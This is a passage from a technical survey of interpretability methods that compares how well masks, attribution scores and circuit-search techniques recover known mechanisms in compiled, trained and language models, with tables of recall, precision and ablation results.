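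Rai and colleagues also show that a single faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Someone who saw only that circuit might have concluded that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. The same could happen with a neuron mask trained on a mixture of templates.

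The three explanations for unstable selections predict different results.

| | Noise | One mechanism, many descriptions | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the search with more prompts | The sets become more alike | Different seeds or methods may still give different sets | The sets settle for each kind of prompt but differ between kinds |
| Testing each set on the other's prompts | Small differences in no consistent direction | Both sets do about equally well | At least one set fails by more than the noise |
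| What to report | The neurons that recur, and how often | Several sets that pass, and what they share | A separate set for each kind of prompt |

Selected circuits can differ for more than one reason at once. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping the connections found in most samples raised accuracy by about five points, which suggests that some of the differences were noise. The different circuits also worked on each other's prompts, which suggests that they were different descriptions of the same mechanism.

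"Many descriptions" could mean that the model has independent copies of a mechanism, or that a search can describe one mechanism with different subsets of its parts. Distinguishing these requires ablating the sets separately and then together. If the copies are independent, like the redundant neurons A and B, only removing both would destroy the behaviour. In the copying study, removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the model had no complete second copy outside it. Nobody has reported the same test for the nearly disjoint edits that install refusal. For the disjoint masks for one fact, the test would involve removing the units for each of two question formats, separately and together, while testing a single format.

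## Testing the methods where the mechanism is known

To test whether a method selects the right neurons, researchers need a model whose mechanism they already know, usually because they put it there. Repeating a search shows only whether a method gives consistent results, and comparing a mask with a ranking shows only whether two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one attribution method to supply the "true" locations is circular, because scoring another method against them measures only how well the two agree.

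### Precision and recall

When the true units are known, overlap with them measures recovery. It has two sides:

precision = true units selected / all units selected

recall = true units selected / all true units

Choosing methods by how closely they agree can reject the most accurate one. Suppose ten neurons carry out a behaviour. A mask and a ranking each select 20 neurons and share 16 of them, for a Jaccard index of 0.67. If both select the same four of the ten neurons and none of the other six, each has a precision of 20% and a recall of 40%. A third method selects eight neurons, including seven of the ten, for a precision of 88% and a recall of 70%, but its Jaccard index with the mask is at most 0.22.

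Selecting more neurons tends to raise recall and lower precision, so a study should report both. Many studies instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true unit scores higher than a randomly chosen other unit. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC can make a method look better than it is when true units are rare. If 18 of Pythia-1b's 131,072 neurons are true and the AUC is 0.99, a true neuron still ranks below about 1,300 of the other neurons on average.

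### Programs compiled into weights

One way to know a model's mechanism is to write its weights without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs in RASP, a small language designed to mirror what transformers can compute, into transformer weights. It turns each operation on a single token into an MLP and each operation that moves information between tokens into an attention head. It then assigns these parts to layers, reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, and fills in the weight matrices.

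Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these values up to the current token. For the input "x a c x", the MLP gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the head gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The true circuit is that MLP, that head and the connections they use. The compiled model also has an attention layer and an MLP layer that do nothing, and a good method should leave them out.

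Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, their learned mask over connections, on this program and on one that reverses a list. It recovered both circuits exactly. This is a useful check that the optimisation can work, but it covers only two tiny models. The two models also needed different settings, with 720 pruning steps for the counting program and 6,000 for the reversal program, where the sparsity penalty had at first tended to be too weak or too strong. In a compiled model, a researcher can detect a bad setting by comparing the result with the known circuit, but this is not possible in GPT-2. There, 12 runs with different seeds gave circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness, but most pairs had Jaccard indices between 0.5 and 0.7.

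Even in a compiled model, the correct set of connections can depend on the ablation method, as Miller and colleagues showed. Bhaskar and colleagues used zero ablation, so the correct set could be different under resampling.

Compiled models also differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share dimensions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled models often have more layers than they need and unusually large embeddings. Lindner and colleagues call the models "not necessarily realistic" and present them partly as a teaching tool.

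### Networks trained to contain a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more realistic weights while keeping the circuit known. They trained 86 small transformers, each to implement a given circuit. Of these circuits, 85 came from compiled programs, and the other was a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for identifying which of two named people receives an object.

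The training works by swapping activations. Suppose a program computes *v* = 3*x* and outputs *v* + 2, and the researchers have decided that one particular component of the network should hold *v*. The output is 5 for *x* = 1 and 14 for *x* = 4. Training rewards the network for three things:

- It gives the right output when nobody intervenes.
- If the chosen component's activation comes from the run with *x* = 4 while the rest of the input is *x* = 1, the output changes to 14.
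- If any other component's activation comes from the run with *x* = 4, the output stays at 5.

Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement. Without it, a network could pass the other two tests even if one outside component added *x* to the output and another subtracted it, because the two would cancel in every normal run. Networks trained without this requirement did have outside components that affected the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks until they passed the swapping tests on every validation example.

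They then compared five search methods on 16 of the networks, using the AUC for connections. ACDC, which replaces connections one at a time, did clearly better than a learned mask over whole components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen score from that mask about 74% of the time. Integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, and a mask over connections was a close third. The plain gradient method did poorly. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between ACDC and the mask over components.

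This comparison is not enough to conclude that masks are worse. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection. Small gradients would hurt both the plain gradient method and a mask trained by gradient descent, but they result from how the networks were built. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not succeed on large ones. That seems right when the method causes the failure, but less so when unusually small gradients cause it.

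Their circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, so the benchmark doesn't directly test methods for selecting neurons. Components outside the circuits have no effect under resampling or mean ablation, but some do under zero ablation, because the training lets them contribute a constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

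### Text written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran the most relevant test for neuron masks in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*. They took 156 sentences that their models had not seen in training, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they started with a new copy of the original model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence.

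They compared two learned masks with three attribution scores. One mask used the hard concrete distribution. The other, called Slimming, is a plain mask whose values start at 1 and stay between 0 and 1. For the results in the table, they wrote each sentence into 0.1% of the neurons, and each method selected its top 0.1% from the whole model. The table shows recall, which equals precision here because the two sets are the same size.

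| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 51.2% | 49.8% | 45.6% | 28.7% |
| Plain mask | 62.7% | 18.1% | 45.0% | 39.1% |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 57.4% | 14.7% | 16.4% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 36.0% | 2.5% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Activations alone | 9.0% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 21.2% |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Every method beat chance by a wide margin, and in the three larger models both masks beat all the attribution scores. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because training a mask takes many neurons into account at once. But even the best result in the largest model missed 61% of the true neurons. A longer list raises recall but lowers precision. In GPT-2, the top 0.5% of neurons under the hard concrete mask included 96% of the true neurons, about 36 out of 37, but at least four in five neurons on that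 list were wrong.

All the methods favoured neurons in the early layers. When Chang and colleagues instead selected the top 0.1% of neurons in each layer, recall for integrated gradients in GPT-2 rose from 36% to about 54%. This helped partly because they had distributed the true neurons randomly across the layers. A learned mechanism may well be concentrated in a few layers, in which case taking the same share from every layer would make the selection worse.

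These numbers and the computing times are now mainly of historical interest, since the test predates relevance patching and Matryoshka masks. For one sequence in Pythia-6.9B, the masks took between 12 seconds and a minute, integrated gradients took 43 minutes, and zeroing every neuron in turn took eight and a half hours. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass, so masks would no longer have their speed advantage.

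The "true" neurons are also hard to identify here. Chang and colleagues note that training may have changed some neurons without making them important, in which case missing them is not a mistake. The model also still needs many of its old neurons to write a grammatical English sentence. A mask trained to preserve the sentence should keep them, but the benchmark counts them as errors. The benchmark measures how well a method finds the neurons whose weights changed, and those are only part of what produces the sentence.

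### Deleting text the model already knew

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, where nobody knows the true neurons. They zeroed the selected neurons and measured how many tokens of the target text the model still predicted correctly. They also measured accuracy on the other memorised texts, where it ideally would not change. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B, where accuracy was close to 100% before the intervention.

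| Method | Neurons zeroed per layer | Accuracy lost on the target | Accuracy lost on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 0.1% | 29.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Hard concrete mask | 0.5% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1% | 16.9 points | 2.3 points |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Chang and colleagues conclude that masks erase more of the target and integrated gradients better preserves everything else, which is true when both methods zero the same number of neurons. But a fairer comparison would hold the damage to the target constant. Zeroing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by the mask damages the target about as much as zeroing the 0.5% chosen by integrated gradients, and damages the other texts slightly less. The same comparison slightly favours the mask in GPT-2 XL and favours integrated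 gradients in Pythia-2.8B, so neither method is clearly more specific.

They also found that the two benchmarks rank the methods in a similar order, which is some reassurance that the artificial injection test measures something relevant. But the similarity holds only for damage to the target, because the injection test did not measure specificity.

Some of the side effects fell on related texts. Zeroing the neurons for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other. This could mean that the mask included the wrong neurons, or that the model really does use shared neurons for related texts. A deletion test cannot distinguish these explanations, but an injection test could if researchers wrote two related texts into separate neurons of the same model and checked whether the mask for one text included neurons that held the other.

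### A later test with personal data

Boglioni and colleagues objected that Chang and colleagues updated only the chosen weights, without ordinary training alongside. In July 2026 they published a larger test. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5%, drawn from most of the model's weights. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights.

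They used this to test methods for making a model forget. They again used the AUC to measure whether a method mostly changed the weights that held the details of the people to be forgotten. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely better than chance, even though they scored each method with whichever of several rules suited it best. A simple method given the right weights in advance scored 0.915. The two methods were almost equally good at stopping the model from giving out the addresses.

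A method can change a model's behaviour almost completely while mostly changing weights that don't store the information. Likewise, a neuron set that passes an intervention test may consist mostly of neurons that don't store it. Boglioni and colleagues then retrained each model briefly on other people's details. The model edited at the right weights leaked fewer of the forgotten email addresses, which suggests that location matters in practice, but the two methods were equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licences.

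This test can't easily be used to score a neuron mask or ranking, because no set of neurons corresponds to one group of people. The researchers assigned individual weights to groups at random, so a neuron with 2,000 output weights would have about 100 in each group.

### The arithmetic neurons in Llama

In a real language model, where nobody planted the mechanism, the closest substitute for a known mechanism is a set of neurons that earlier researchers found by other means. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht and colleagues, reported such a set for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, and Shilov and colleagues used it to test their gradient score. They computed the score on 256 prompts of each of four kinds and took the 40 highest-scoring neurons for each kind.

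| Questions about | Known neurons recovered | Recall | Precision | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17 of 28 | 61% | 43% | 70% |
| Hours | 20 of 26 | 77% | 50% | 65% |
| Months | 13 of 16 | 81% | 33% | 40% |
| Weekdays | 14 of 15 | 93% | 35% | 38% |

All 40 neurons came from layer 18, which contains all the known neurons. This makes the task much easier than searching the whole model, because the method only has to rank 14,336 neurons instead of 458,752. The recovery is still far better than chance, since 40 random neurons from that layer would include, on average, about 0.08 of the 28 known addition neurons. The result shows that the score can rank neurons well within the right layer, but not that it could have identified that layer.

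Feucht and colleagues also had to infer the reference set, by matching neurons' output weights to learned subspaces. That method is quite different from a gradient score, but both rely on the model's responses to prompts from the same dataset. The reference set may also be incomplete. It doesn't include 23 of the top 40 neurons for addition, and some of these may matter in ways that output-weight alignment doesn't capture. Shilov and colleagues' group of eight neurons for addition spans layers 18 and 19, so the reference set for layer 18 probably leaves out part of the mechanism. The recall and precision in the table are therefore better read as agreement between two fairly independent methods than as recovery of a known answer.

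### Redundancy in built and learned mechanisms

Built mechanisms are probably easier to find than learned ones because they have fewer backups. The training in InterpBench removes backups. In the invented model where neuron A or neuron B is enough for "are", suppose the researchers had chosen A to represent a plural subject. Training would require that switching A off change the verb to "is". B would prevent this, so training would continue until B no longer had any effect.

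Learned mechanisms can be much more redundant. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They ablated the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the "always on" ones, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the intact model's.

| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None of the six | 4.56 |
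| The strongest one | 0.68 |
| The strongest one and one other | 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except the strongest | 0.06–0.07 |

If a benchmark listed all six as the true mechanism, a mask that kept only the best pair would have a recall of 33%, even though it reproduces the predictions almost perfectly. The low recall would be due to redundancy in the mechanism, not a fault in the search. Other groups are much less redundant. In the group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

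Circuits that researchers worked out by hand may be incomplete. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the researchers usually tested one ablation at a time, so they could have missed interactions. If a mask includes a backup head that they overlooked, comparing the mask with the published circuit counts that head as a false positive. Edge Pruning matched the published heads slightly better than ACDC on the indirect object identification task and slightly worse on the Greater-Than task. The published circuits are too uncertain for such small differences to favour either method.

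Researchers could build redundancy into a test by writing a sentence into one group of neurons, as Chang and colleagues did, then zeroing that group and writing the same sentence into a second group, so that either group alone is enough. A mask that found only one group would have a recall of 50% at best. Ablating that group would leave the sentence intact, so the test would also show whether a researcher's later checks can reveal the copy the mask missed.
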